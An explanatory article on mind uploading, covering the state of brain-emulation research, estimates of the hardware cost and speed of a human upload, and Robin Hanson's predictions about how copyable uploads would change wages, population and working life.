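# Mind uploading and its consequences for society: science, abundance and self-improvement

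## What an upload is and how it differs from a human worker

Mind uploading would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail to build a computer model, called an upload, that thinks and acts as that person would. Neuroscientists mostly use the term "whole-brain emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's behavior by reproducing its internal workings. The economist Robin Hanson shortens this to "em". Nobody has made an upload of a human or any other mammal.

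An upload of an experienced lawyer would have the lawyer's knowledge of the law, the clients' habits and the unwritten rules of the office. It would also be data on a computer, so people could copy it, speed it up, archive it and alter it. Most predictions about how uploads would affect wages, growth, research and political power depend on both of these properties.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared making an upload to porting software. Programmers can move a program to a new kind of machine without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. In a brain, the equivalent of that language is how individual cells and synapses behave. If scientists had a good enough model of how each cell or synapse changes state in response to its neighbors, and could read the state and connections of every one, they could assemble a working mind while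 knowing very little about how minds work.

The idea is older than Hanson's article. The gerontologist George Martin suggested in 1971 that people might preserve their brains until computers could take over the contents. The roboticist Hans Moravec discussed the idea in his 1979 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, where he also estimated that the brain had about a million times the processing power of a typical AI laboratory's computer. His 1988 book *Mind Children* made the idea widely known through the story of a surgeon who replaces a brain with software piece by piece while the patient stays awake. *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes the same procedure and, for people put off by it, an alternative that uses one high-resolution scan of the whole brain. Hanson's 1994 article added the question of what the economy would look like afterwards. In 2008 Anders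 Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, wrote a technical roadmap for whole-brain emulation, which people in the field still use as their starting point.

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts that roadmap's distinction between simulations and emulations. Both give the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, but a simulation can do so by any means, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail.

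An example of a simulation is a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. It would pick up the writer's style and opinions, and might well fool a reader. But if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

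For anyone who wants work done, the practical difference between an emulation and a simulation lies in unfamiliar situations, which are common in jobs. An emulation gives a reason to expect the right behavior in cases that nobody has tested. A simulation that handled every new case would be just as useful to an employer, but it is hard to know in advance whether one will.

Some projects with similar-sounding names aim for simulation rather than emulation. *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes Stanford's Digital Brain Project, which plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. This imaging can't resolve single neurons, so although the model may learn about human brains in general, it won't be an emulation of any particular brain.

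### From a brain to a working model

Researchers first record which neurons fire and when in a living animal, and use light to switch particular neurons on or off to see what changes. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Correcting the first complete map of a fly's brain took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The slicing destroys the brain, so a human upload made this way would have no living original.

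A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, or how the receiving cell responds. Modelers have to supply these properties, and the easiest way is to assume them. In a model of the whole fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. It adds incoming signals to a total that leaks away over time, and it fires when that total crosses a threshold. As Mineault explains, Shiu's team gave every neuron the same threshold and the same timing. To set the strength of each connection, the team multiplied its synapse count by one constant, chosen by trial and error for the entire brain, and made the result negative for connections from inhibitory neurons.

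This worked surprisingly well. The model identified pathways behind feeding and grooming, so the wiring alone holds a lot of information about function, at least in flies. Flies are a favorable case, though, because their brains vary little between individuals and, as Mineault notes, learning shapes function far more in the mammalian cortex. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, yet no one has managed to emulate its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to do it.

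How much more a model needs is an open question. Hanson argued that a good enough model of the small parts should exist because brain states are stable against small disturbances. A reader commenting on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical 2026 essay, objected that about a microgram of LSD reaching the brain drastically changes a person's thinking without changing the brain's wiring. Another reader replied that LSD's effect already shows up in a small group of neurons in a dish, so cheap tests would catch such an error. That seems right for errors someone thinks to test for. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells, hormones, neuropeptides and several other things that might be necessary, and say that only experiments can settle whether they are.

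Probably the worst difficulty in uploading a human is working out what most neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody knows how to do yet. Modelers would have to do this because no method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once, spike by spike, and physical limits may rule out such recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future.

The finished model also needs a body, real or virtual, with senses that feed the brain and movements that the brain controls. Hanson expected an upload without a body to go mad. He thought very crude eyes and fingers would be enough at first for work such as mathematics or writing novels.

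The model also has to keep changing. A brain learns and remembers through changes in and between its neurons, called plasticity. An upload without plasticity would keep its old knowledge but, like a patient who can't form new memories, couldn't retain a new client's name. The web edition of Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025* sets minimum requirements for a brain emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, at least simple model neurons, and timing as fast as real spikes. It doesn't require plasticity, so a model could meet this standard and still be useless as an office worker.

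### How far the work has come

The table draws on both editions of the 2025 report, with newer maps for the fly.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | about 300 | complete, for about ten individuals | some behaviors, with a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing in progress in 2025 | particular circuits, such as eye movement |
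| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimeter of visual cortex | parts of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimeter, with 104 neurons fully checked | feasibility tests on supercomputers |

The FlyWire consortium mapped the female fly brain, and its main paper, published in October 2024, covers 139,255 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced the male map in September. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives its neuron count as 166,700. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord.

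A much bolder claim came between those two maps. On March 8, 2026, Andregg (2026) said in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his San Francisco startup, Eon Systems, had uploaded a fly with "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly walking toward food, stopping to groom itself, and eating.

Two days later, Eon Systems published a much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual fly body with 87 joints. When sugar touches a leg in the virtual world, for example, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "forward", "turn" or "groom". The body carries these out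 for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again. The team chose by hand how strongly a neuron's firing should affect the body. Plasticity, learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are "largely missing", so this fly cannot learn where it last found food.

Critics focused on the body, which came with controllers that could already walk and groom. In a real fly, that takes about 15,000 nerve-cord neurons, none of which Eon modeled. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, replacing the connectome with a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could produce much the same video. Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a related point with an experiment. She connected a model of the *worm's* connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the link between them by reinforcement learning (trial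 and error with rewards) until the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly "is not a full blown copy".

The comparison with Brunton's hybrid is slightly inexact because accounts differ on how Eon joined its parts. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used reinforcement learning, while Eon Systems describes links set by hand and walking controllers that learned by imitation. A trained link can make almost any network look competent, which is harder to do with a hand-set link. The objection about the script holds under either account.

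A better test would look inside the model. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation asks whether a digital fly's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and whether the model carries the memories of one individual. Researchers could teach a fly something, map its brain, and check whether the model contains that memory. Nobody has shown this for any animal, and keeping what a worker has learned is almost the whole reason to upload a trained one.

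The release of the male map prompted many hobby projects, including a simulated fly that plays the video game *Beat Saber*. Its maker admitted that it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. Mineault reviewed these projects in September 2026 and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". No human emulation exists. In May the Allen Institute, a research center whose investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report, said one was probably a few decades away.

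### Four things a human worker cannot do

Suppose the technical problems gave way. Four properties would then set an upload apart from the person it came from.

An upload can be in many places at once because people can copy it. A hospital short of radiologists could train one upload and have five hundred copies at work the same evening. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a million copies of one trained worker. The copies start out identical but diverge because each learns only from its own cases.

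An upload can run at different speeds, depending on the hardware. At ten times human speed, it could draft in one working day contracts that would take a human lawyer two weeks. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives speed and repeated copying as the two reasons uploads might become very powerful.

People can save an upload and restore it later. A software company could save an uploaded engineer's state on the morning after she has mastered a large program, then begin every new task from that rested and fully briefed version. Hanson suggested that a mind might grow odd or stop learning after hundreds of years of experience, and that its owner could then go back to a younger copy.

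Finally, people can edit an upload. A freight company might make a night dispatcher less prone to boredom, provided someone knew which connections to change. Useful editing requires an understanding of the brain, which people don't need in order to port one. Copying, saving and speeding up an upload are easier because they require only that it be readable data on a suitable machine. *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial intelligence, already describes a mind that people copy a thousand times and store on magnetic tape.

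Being software also has drawbacks. Unlike a human worker, an upload could be stolen in a data breach, and Hanson feared that pirates who obtained a single copy might make millions of enslaved duplicates.

The economic argument requires an upload to keep acting like a capable person for months, learning as it goes and willing to do the job. It doesn't depend on whether the upload is the person whose brain was scanned. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about that, and some find the prospect repellent. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." That is a good reason for her not to volunteer, but it doesn't affect how well an upload drafts contracts, or what happens to the clients who need them and the lawyers who lose the business. The argument also doesn't depend on whether the upload feels anything, although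 that matters a great deal in judging who gains.

Identity does matter for the supply of volunteers. If most people believe the scan would kill them, few will agree to it. Hanson argued that even very few volunteers would be enough for uploads to displace other workers, though more slowly, because those few could make copies that trained for whichever trades paid well.

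## What an upload would cost to run and how fast it could think

Even with a volunteer and a perfect scan, an upload would be of little economic use if the computers that run it cost too much. Estimates of that cost differ by a factor of millions, mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a working model needs.

The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. Zanichelli and colleagues compare how much arithmetic different neuron models need. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind in Shiu's fly model, takes as few as 4 to 40 operations for each simulated millisecond. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which tracks the sodium and potassium channels that produce a real spike, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Modelers can also split a neuron into compartments so that its branches respond to their inputs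 separately, but this requires computing the channels in each compartment. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, but some models use thousands. Simulating every atom is infeasible at this scale, because such simulations rarely cover more than a few microseconds.

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if it were modeled as a network of simple units, 10¹⁸ with spiking neurons, and 10²² with the electrical behavior of each part of each cell. They estimated up to 10³⁰ for models that follow molecules. An H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, can do about 67 trillion FLOP/s on this kind of work. The arithmetic for the network model would take 15 of these chips, the spiking model 15,000, and the electrical model 150 million, which is probably more than the world has.

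### From operations to chips

For the 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two reference cases, a simpler one with integrate-and-fire neurons and a more detailed one with five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. They concluded that the detailed case would need a computing cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 H100 GPUs. Neither case is an upper limit, because both leave out glial cells, neuromodulators and the long-term plasticity that even the detailed model would need to form new memories.

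djbinder, in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, worked out what the detailed case would cost. The calculation starts with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, which the computer updates 10,000 times for each second of brain time. Each synapse takes about 8 operations per update. The total is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the neurons themselves account for only 2 percent of it. Dividing by the H100's 67 trillion gives about 200,000 chips. Reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second is an even bigger burden than the arithmetic, and raises the number to somewhere between 400,000 and a million.

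Most of these updates are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second on average, so in more than 99.9 percent of updates no spike has reached the synapse. A program can leave each synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculate all the change since the last one in a single step. djbinder estimates that this would cut the total by a factor of 10 to 50, and that storing numbers less precisely would double the speed. Adding long-term plasticity roughly doubles the arithmetic. The result is between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which about 5,000 H100s could handle.

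Memory use is harder to reduce, because the chips have to hold the strengths, connections and learning state of all the synapses even while most are idle. This data comes to 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. djbinder concludes that one upload at human speed would need hardware equivalent to 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with a central estimate of 20,000. At a cloud price of $2 per chip-hour, the central estimate comes to $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

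### How well the estimate holds up

djbinder used Anthropic's AI model Claude extensively for the estimates and the writing, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the full calculation. Much of it agrees with the 2025 report. The starting figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ comes from the report's data repository. It implies about 700 operations per millisecond for each compartment, which is within the normal range for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. The firing rates are also close to the 0.5 to 4 spikes a second that Zanichelli and colleagues give as typical for human cortex and hippocampus at baseline.

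As djbinder points out, the report's comparison with Colossus uses the peak speed of the H100's matrix-multiplication circuits, but brain models can't use those because the models' connections are too sparse and irregular. Without those circuits, Colossus would have had only about half the speed that the detailed case requires.

The number of synapses is less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The most precise count, 164 trillion, covers only the neocortex, which has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons, so a total of 170 trillion leaves only 6 trillion for the rest of the brain. Memory grows in proportion to the number of synapses, so an upload with 1,000 trillion would need about six times as many chips as one with 170 trillion.

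djbinder's central estimate of 20,000 H100s also assumes that engineers could remove many of the weakest synapses without harm, a step called pruning. Without it, the appendix's estimate is about 3.5 petabytes even after the reduction in precision, enough to fill the memory of roughly 40,000 H100s. The main text describes pruning as a way to reduce the cost further, but the central estimate already includes it. Nobody has validated pruning on a detailed brain model, and the weak synapses might hold some of what a person has learned.

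The last column of the table assumes a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, a figure djbinder takes from the *AI 2027* forecast.

| Pruning | Memory | H100-equivalents | Price per hour | Uploads if every chip ran them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 |
| moderate | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 |
| aggressive | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 |

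The first row is the safest estimate because it doesn't rely on an untested shortcut, and another estimate supports it. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, also arrives at 20,000 GPUs (the H100 is a type of GPU), but for a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons. Schons expects even that model to run slowly because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. A much more detailed model that also learns is unlikely to fit on the same hardware.

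At these prices, the computing power needed to run uploads would limit their number, even though copying them is easy. The hospital with five hundred uploaded radiologists would need 10 to 20 million H100-equivalents, a quarter to a half of the forecast world supply. One percent of that supply could run 10 to 20 uploads.

### Why fast chips don't make fast minds

The transistors on a chip switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. An upload's speed advantage over a human would be smaller than this difference suggests, because each chip would have to simulate many neurons. In a brain, all the neurons work at the same time, each on its own hardware. In an upload running on 20,000 chips, each chip would have to work through 4.3 million neurons.

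The chips also have to stay synchronized. For each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, every chip updates its neurons, sends their spikes to the chips that hold the receiving neurons, and collects the spikes from other chips. The next step can't begin until every chip has finished, so one slow chip delays all the others.

To run at human speed, the computer has to finish each step in 100 microseconds. djbinder calculates that updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for spikes and synapses. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. The limit for this hardware is therefore about five times human speed. At that speed, an hour of real time would still cost $40,000, but the upload would do five hours of work in it.

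Paying for more chips could make an upload somewhat faster, because each chip would have fewer neurons to update. This stops helping well before 100 times human speed, where a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back. Chips could perhaps exchange spikes less often, since a spike in a real brain can take a millisecond or more to reach a distant neuron. That would reduce the network delays, but the chips would still have to do the same amount of arithmetic.

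Even five times human speed looks optimistic on the appendix's own figures. At one spike per neuron per second, the chips would have to move 10 to 15 petabytes of synapse data every second. Because the data are scattered around the memory, each chip would reach only 10 to 30 percent of its peak rate of 3 terabytes a second. Moving the data would therefore take roughly 11,000 to 50,000 chips, about as many as the memory requires, yet the appendix treats data movement as a solved problem. Running at five times human speed would mean five times as many spikes per second of real time, and so five times as much data to move. Some cortical neurons also reach 10 to 20 spikes a second or more during a task, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. This hardware may be able to run an upload at human speed, but five times human speed would probably take more chips, perhaps several times as many.

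More biological detail makes an upload slower as well as more expensive to run. Updating only when a spike arrives saves computation at the synapses, but Hodgkin–Huxley neurons must be updated at every step because their state changes continuously. If a faithful model needed 200 compartments per neuron instead of five, updating the neurons would take about 440 microseconds per step, and the same 20,000 chips would run the upload at less than a quarter of human speed.

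The largest test so far ran far slower than that. Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs, in work published in 2024. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* reports that five minutes of brain time took about ten hours, or 1/120 of real-time speed, but this was the slowest case. The team's 2023 preprint, *Digital Twin Brain*, reports that one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times, and 118.8 seconds at 30 times. The first is closest to normal human firing rates, so 1/65 is the fairer figure.

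When the neurons fired about four times as often, the running time less than doubled. Extending that trend to a brain with no firing gives roughly 50 seconds, so most of the 65 seconds probably went on work that continues whether or not neurons fire. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), an earlier preprint by the same team, explains that the slowest GPU determined the total time, and that memory largely determined how many neurons each GPU could hold.

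The Fudan model was also much simpler than an upload would have to be. Its integrate-and-fire neurons averaged about 600 synapses each, which Schons puts at five to ten times too few. The team inferred the wiring from MRI scans of Feng's own brain, and those scans could not show individual cells. On the other hand, each GPU had only 16 gigabytes of memory, a fifth of an H100's, and simulations are getting faster. In 2021 a Japanese team's model of the cerebellum alone, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time on a supercomputer with 82,944 nodes. Still, djbinder's five times human speed would be more than 300 times faster than the best Fudan result, with a more demanding model.

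### What could make uploads cheaper

In his 1994 scenario, Hanson assumes that the hardware for an upload becomes cheap, because copies can displace workers only if running one costs less than hiring a person. An upload that cost $40,000 an hour to run would be about 200 times as expensive as a senior professional.

djbinder cites a well-known, much lower estimate from a 2020 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's cognitive work was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which fifteen H100s could supply for $30 an hour. But he was estimating what it would take to perform the same tasks as a brain, which doesn't require reproducing any particular person's brain. His figure also doesn't cover memory. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, about a twentieth of a bit per synapse, while djbinder estimates that describing a synapse takes around 100 bits. An upload could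 cost so little only if there were a far more compact way to store what a person knows.

Ordinary progress in chips will help uploads less than the growth in arithmetic speed suggests, because uploads depend mostly on how fast chips can read their memory and exchange data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of exchanging data between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that is about 240-fold for arithmetic, but only 10-fold for reading memory and 5-fold for exchanging data. Memory capacity has also grown a great deal, though more slowly than arithmetic speed. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough on these figures to hold one upload.

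Neuromorphic chips, which compute only when spikes arrive, might do better. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain's neurons would fit on about 75 such systems, but 170 trillion synapses would need more than 1,300. These chips suit simple neuron models much better than Hodgkin–Huxley ones, so how much they could save again depends on how much detail an upload needs.

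The largest saving might come from distillation, in which engineers train a small network to give the same outputs as a large one. djbinder guesses that the next few seconds of an upload's behavior would take fairly little compute to capture this way. Training would be easiest if engineers could use the firing of separate brain regions, because outward behavior carries far less information. Capturing how someone's memories and beliefs develop over months is harder, since the full upload might have to live through those months to supply the training data. djbinder notes that this raises serious moral concerns, because it could mean running a person through years of experience to produce a copy that costs less to run.

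A year of such data would cost $350 million at human speed, or $700 million without pruning. That may not be prohibitive, because a law firm would pay it once and could then copy the small network freely. Over 10,000 copies, $350 million comes to $35,000 each. It is less clear whether the copies would be worth having. A distilled upload is a simulation, not an emulation, so the firm would have to find out whether the small network handles an unfamiliar case as the original lawyer would, and whether it still does after six months on the job.

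## How copying would change wages and population

A shortage of lawyers or radiologists can last for years, because each new one has to grow up and then train for a long time. If uploads cost less to run than people cost to hire, a firm could end the shortage by buying more chips to run copies. Hanson worked out in 1994 what this would do to wages, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) builds on that argument.

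### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care either way about having copies of herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with none of them. The lawyer might well agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends largely on what the copy can earn.

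If lawyers' wages are high, a copy can borrow the price of her hardware, repay the loan from her earnings and still have enough to live on, so nobody has to give her anything. The original might also enjoy the copy's company but dislike competing with her for work. Taking all this into account, the original has some lowest income at which she still thinks another copy is worth making, and she keeps copying herself while the wage is above that level.

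Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so the wage falls. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an upload's hardware costs $20,000 a year including loan repayments. Ana, an upload, wants each copy to have at least $30,000 left over, so she stops copying herself when the wage falls to $50,000. Ben, another upload, is content with $5,000, so he continues until it falls to $25,000. Ana's copies and all the human lawyers then have to accept $25,000 or leave the field. Many of them leave, but there are still more contract lawyers than ever, because so many are copies of Ben.

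A few uploads willing to copy themselves are therefore enough to lower wages. Today, a lawyer who would work for $25,000 can fill only one job, which doesn't noticeably change the going rate, but Ben can fill every job with copies of himself. The wage depends on the least demanding upload who can do the work, so it hardly matters if 99 percent of uploads find copying themselves at that wage repugnant.

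Hanson adds the condition that too many people must be willing to copy themselves for them to conspire to keep wages up. If Ben were the only one, he could limit the number of his copies and charge more. Hanson expects some families of copies to do this, much as software companies charge more than the cost of a download to recover what they spent writing the program.

Copies could also train for trades in which no upload had experience. This would take time, because people learn most jobs mainly by working alongside others, and at first most of those coworkers would be humans working at human speed.

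On the website for *The Age of Em*, Hanson says he expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to upload minds. Most of the extra pay for talent would disappear too, because copying would make talent plentiful. In an excerpt on the economics site Econlib, he points out that employers now hire fewer lawyers than they otherwise might because lawyers cost more than janitors. Apart from training, an upload lawyer would cost little more than an upload janitor, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

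In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) predicted that human wages would fall to the cost of the machines that compete with human workers. That wage would cover an upload's chips and power but not a person's food and rent, so people would have to live on property, investments or help from others.

### Who would be copied most

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall until people can barely survive. For the last few centuries output has grown faster than population, and people have become richer. Hanson suspects that this is temporary, since groups that want large families will eventually outnumber those that don't. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. The economy has kept ahead of population because human generations are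 slow. Uploads would need no childhood, so their population could grow as fast as factories could build computers and borrowers could raise the money to pay for them.

Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting on *The Age of Em*, objected that Malthus relied on sexual desire to keep the population growing, and that uploads have no such drive. But as the contract lawyer's case shows, a lender profits from another copy whenever the wage exceeds the cost of running it, so the population can grow even if nobody wants more uploads for their own sake. There must still be demand for what the copies produce. When Woolsey asked what that would be, Hanson replied that an economy near subsistence mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for uploads means things like computers, energy and cooling.

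Hanson gives two ways the growth could end. Wages might fall until almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making. Or they might fall to subsistence, where any further cut would make uploads too unproductive to earn even the lower wage. If people's values stayed as they are now, the first would probably happen, because few of the people who would be productive as uploads would agree to live at subsistence. Hanson expects the second to be closer to the truth, because copying would change which values are common.

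For example, suppose that only one of 100 uploads is willing to make copies at a low wage, and that every willing upload makes ten copies in each round of copying. After one round there are 11 willing uploads and 99 unwilling ones. After two rounds there are 121 willing ones, a majority, and after three there are 1,331, or 93 percent of the total, even though no upload has changed its mind. Human evolution works far more slowly, partly because children often reject their parents' values, while a copy starts with exactly the values of the original.

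At current hardware costs, this growth couldn't continue for long. Three rounds would bring the population to 1,430, and by the estimates in the previous section, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only 1,000 to 4,000 uploads.

The people who multiplied would be productive and willing to work for little, and they would value life even when it was hard. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, since they are the most likely to repay. Hanson also expects selection to favor uploads who see the deletion of a copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. These uploads would accept ventures in which most copies fail and run out of money.

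In the long run, the largest families of copies would be those that invested best, in skills and rest as well as in new copies. An upload who made copies just because he liked having them around would become numerous for a while, but his copies would earn a poor return, so they could afford fewer new copies later. Selection would favor giving up any leisure or comfort that didn't earn back its cost, but it wouldn't favor poverty for its own sake.

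### Working life in *The Age of Em*

In 2012 Hanson guessed that most uploads would be copies of about 300 people. In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", his word for all the copies of one person. He describes them as about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says most uploads would be near a middle age, when people are most productive. Hanson doesn't claim much certainty for this picture. If his main assumptions hold, he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations.

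These uploads work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. In the 2012 talk, about 80 percent of their work is office work in virtual reality, and the rest uses physical bodies built for the task. Poverty is less unpleasant for them than for humans, because a virtual home can be spotless and beautiful at little cost and nobody has to go hungry. Uploads at subsistence lack free time, because each hour of leisure uses hardware that someone has to pay for.

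Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of the work. An employer makes a spur at the start of the working day and deletes or retires it by the end, often after a single task of about an hour. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns on the job is lost with it.

One of his examples is a plumber with a thousand copies. Each morning they all leave to do a two-hour job, and afterwards all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day off, and the next morning he is copied another thousand times. He remembers a life of two-hour working days, but if he is awake for 16 hours, the thousand copies together work 2,000 hours that day and have 14 hours of leisure.

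In his review on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander applies the idea of restarting a rested copy to surgeons, whom an employer could replace with fresh copies whenever they got tired. This works only if the surgeon doesn't need to remember the previous patient. A contract lawyer would be harder to replace this way, because she has to remember what the other side conceded yesterday.

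Alexander worries most about what employers might do to uploads' minds. They could copy a stimulant's mental effects, without its effects on the body, until a worker couldn't daydream. They might also control the parts of the brain that produce pleasure, leaving a worker with no wish to do anything but work. Hanson considers such extreme cases implausible. He notes that between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week and were still recognizably like people today. His example shows that long hours needn't change people much, but it doesn't rule out what Alexander fears, because employers then couldn't adjust workers' brains.

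### When an upload would cost less than a person

None of this can happen while an hour of an upload's thought costs $40,000. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives that estimate for an upload running at human speed, and it is 200 times the $200 an hour that a senior professional costs. At five times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much as the professional.

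If the price of hardware halves every two years, an upload that starts at 200 times a human professional's wage would match that wage after about 7.6 halvings, or 15 years. An upload that starts at 40 times the wage would take 5.3 halvings, or nearly 11 years. Counting from 2026, uploads would therefore match the professional's wage between 2037 and 2041.

The table shows how long this takes if prices fall more slowly. Its last row uses the cost without pruning weak synapses.

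| Starting cost compared with a $200 worker | Halvings needed | Years, if prices halve every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 times | 5.3 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| 200 times | 7.6 | 15 | 23 | 31 |
| 400 times | 8.6 | 17 | 26 | 35 |

The length of the wait depends most on how fast prices fall. Doubling the starting cost adds only one halving period to the wait, while doubling the length of each period doubles the entire wait. A two-year halving period may well be too optimistic, because the speed of reading memory has doubled only about every three years and the speed of exchanging data between chips about every four. If upload prices followed either trend, the wait would be closer to the figures on the right-hand side of the table.

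An error in the biology is the exception. If a faithful upload needed a thousand times as much computing as djbinder assumes, that would add ten halvings, which would take 20 years even at the fastest rate in the table. A compact way to store what a person knows could remove most of the wait.

Once uploads match a senior professional's price, replacing someone who earns $20 an hour would take another 3.3 halvings, or almost seven years, so uploads would probably reach the best-paid office work first. Sleep also adds to the cost, because an upload that works 12 hours a day but occupies its chips for 24 costs twice as much per working hour, unless its employer can keep restarting a rested copy. All these figures assume that uploads compete with people, but djbinder expects them to compete with AI systems that cost far less than either.

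### What could keep wages up

The need for a body would protect some jobs for a while. Hanson thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers, since an upload janitor needs a robot as well as a computer. The wage for such work couldn't fall below the combined cost of the robot and the computer. Janitors might still earn less than they do now if displaced office workers applied for the same jobs.

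Copies also lack variety. A law firm staffed by a thousand copies of Ben might miss the same loophole in every contract. Hanson accepts that this would hurt creative trades, but he thinks uniformity would help others, because a client who has worked with one Ben knows what to expect from the rest. He also suggests that a member of a clan of a million copies would try hard to be different. Firms that needed variety could hire from several clans, and competition among a few hundred clans would probably push wages down. The need for variety would keep pay high only where very few clans could do the work.

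A government could limit copying directly, but Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or a strong international agreement, a ban in one country would only delay uploads until another country developed them. He thought that if voters demanded action, politicians would do better to tax copies than to forbid them.

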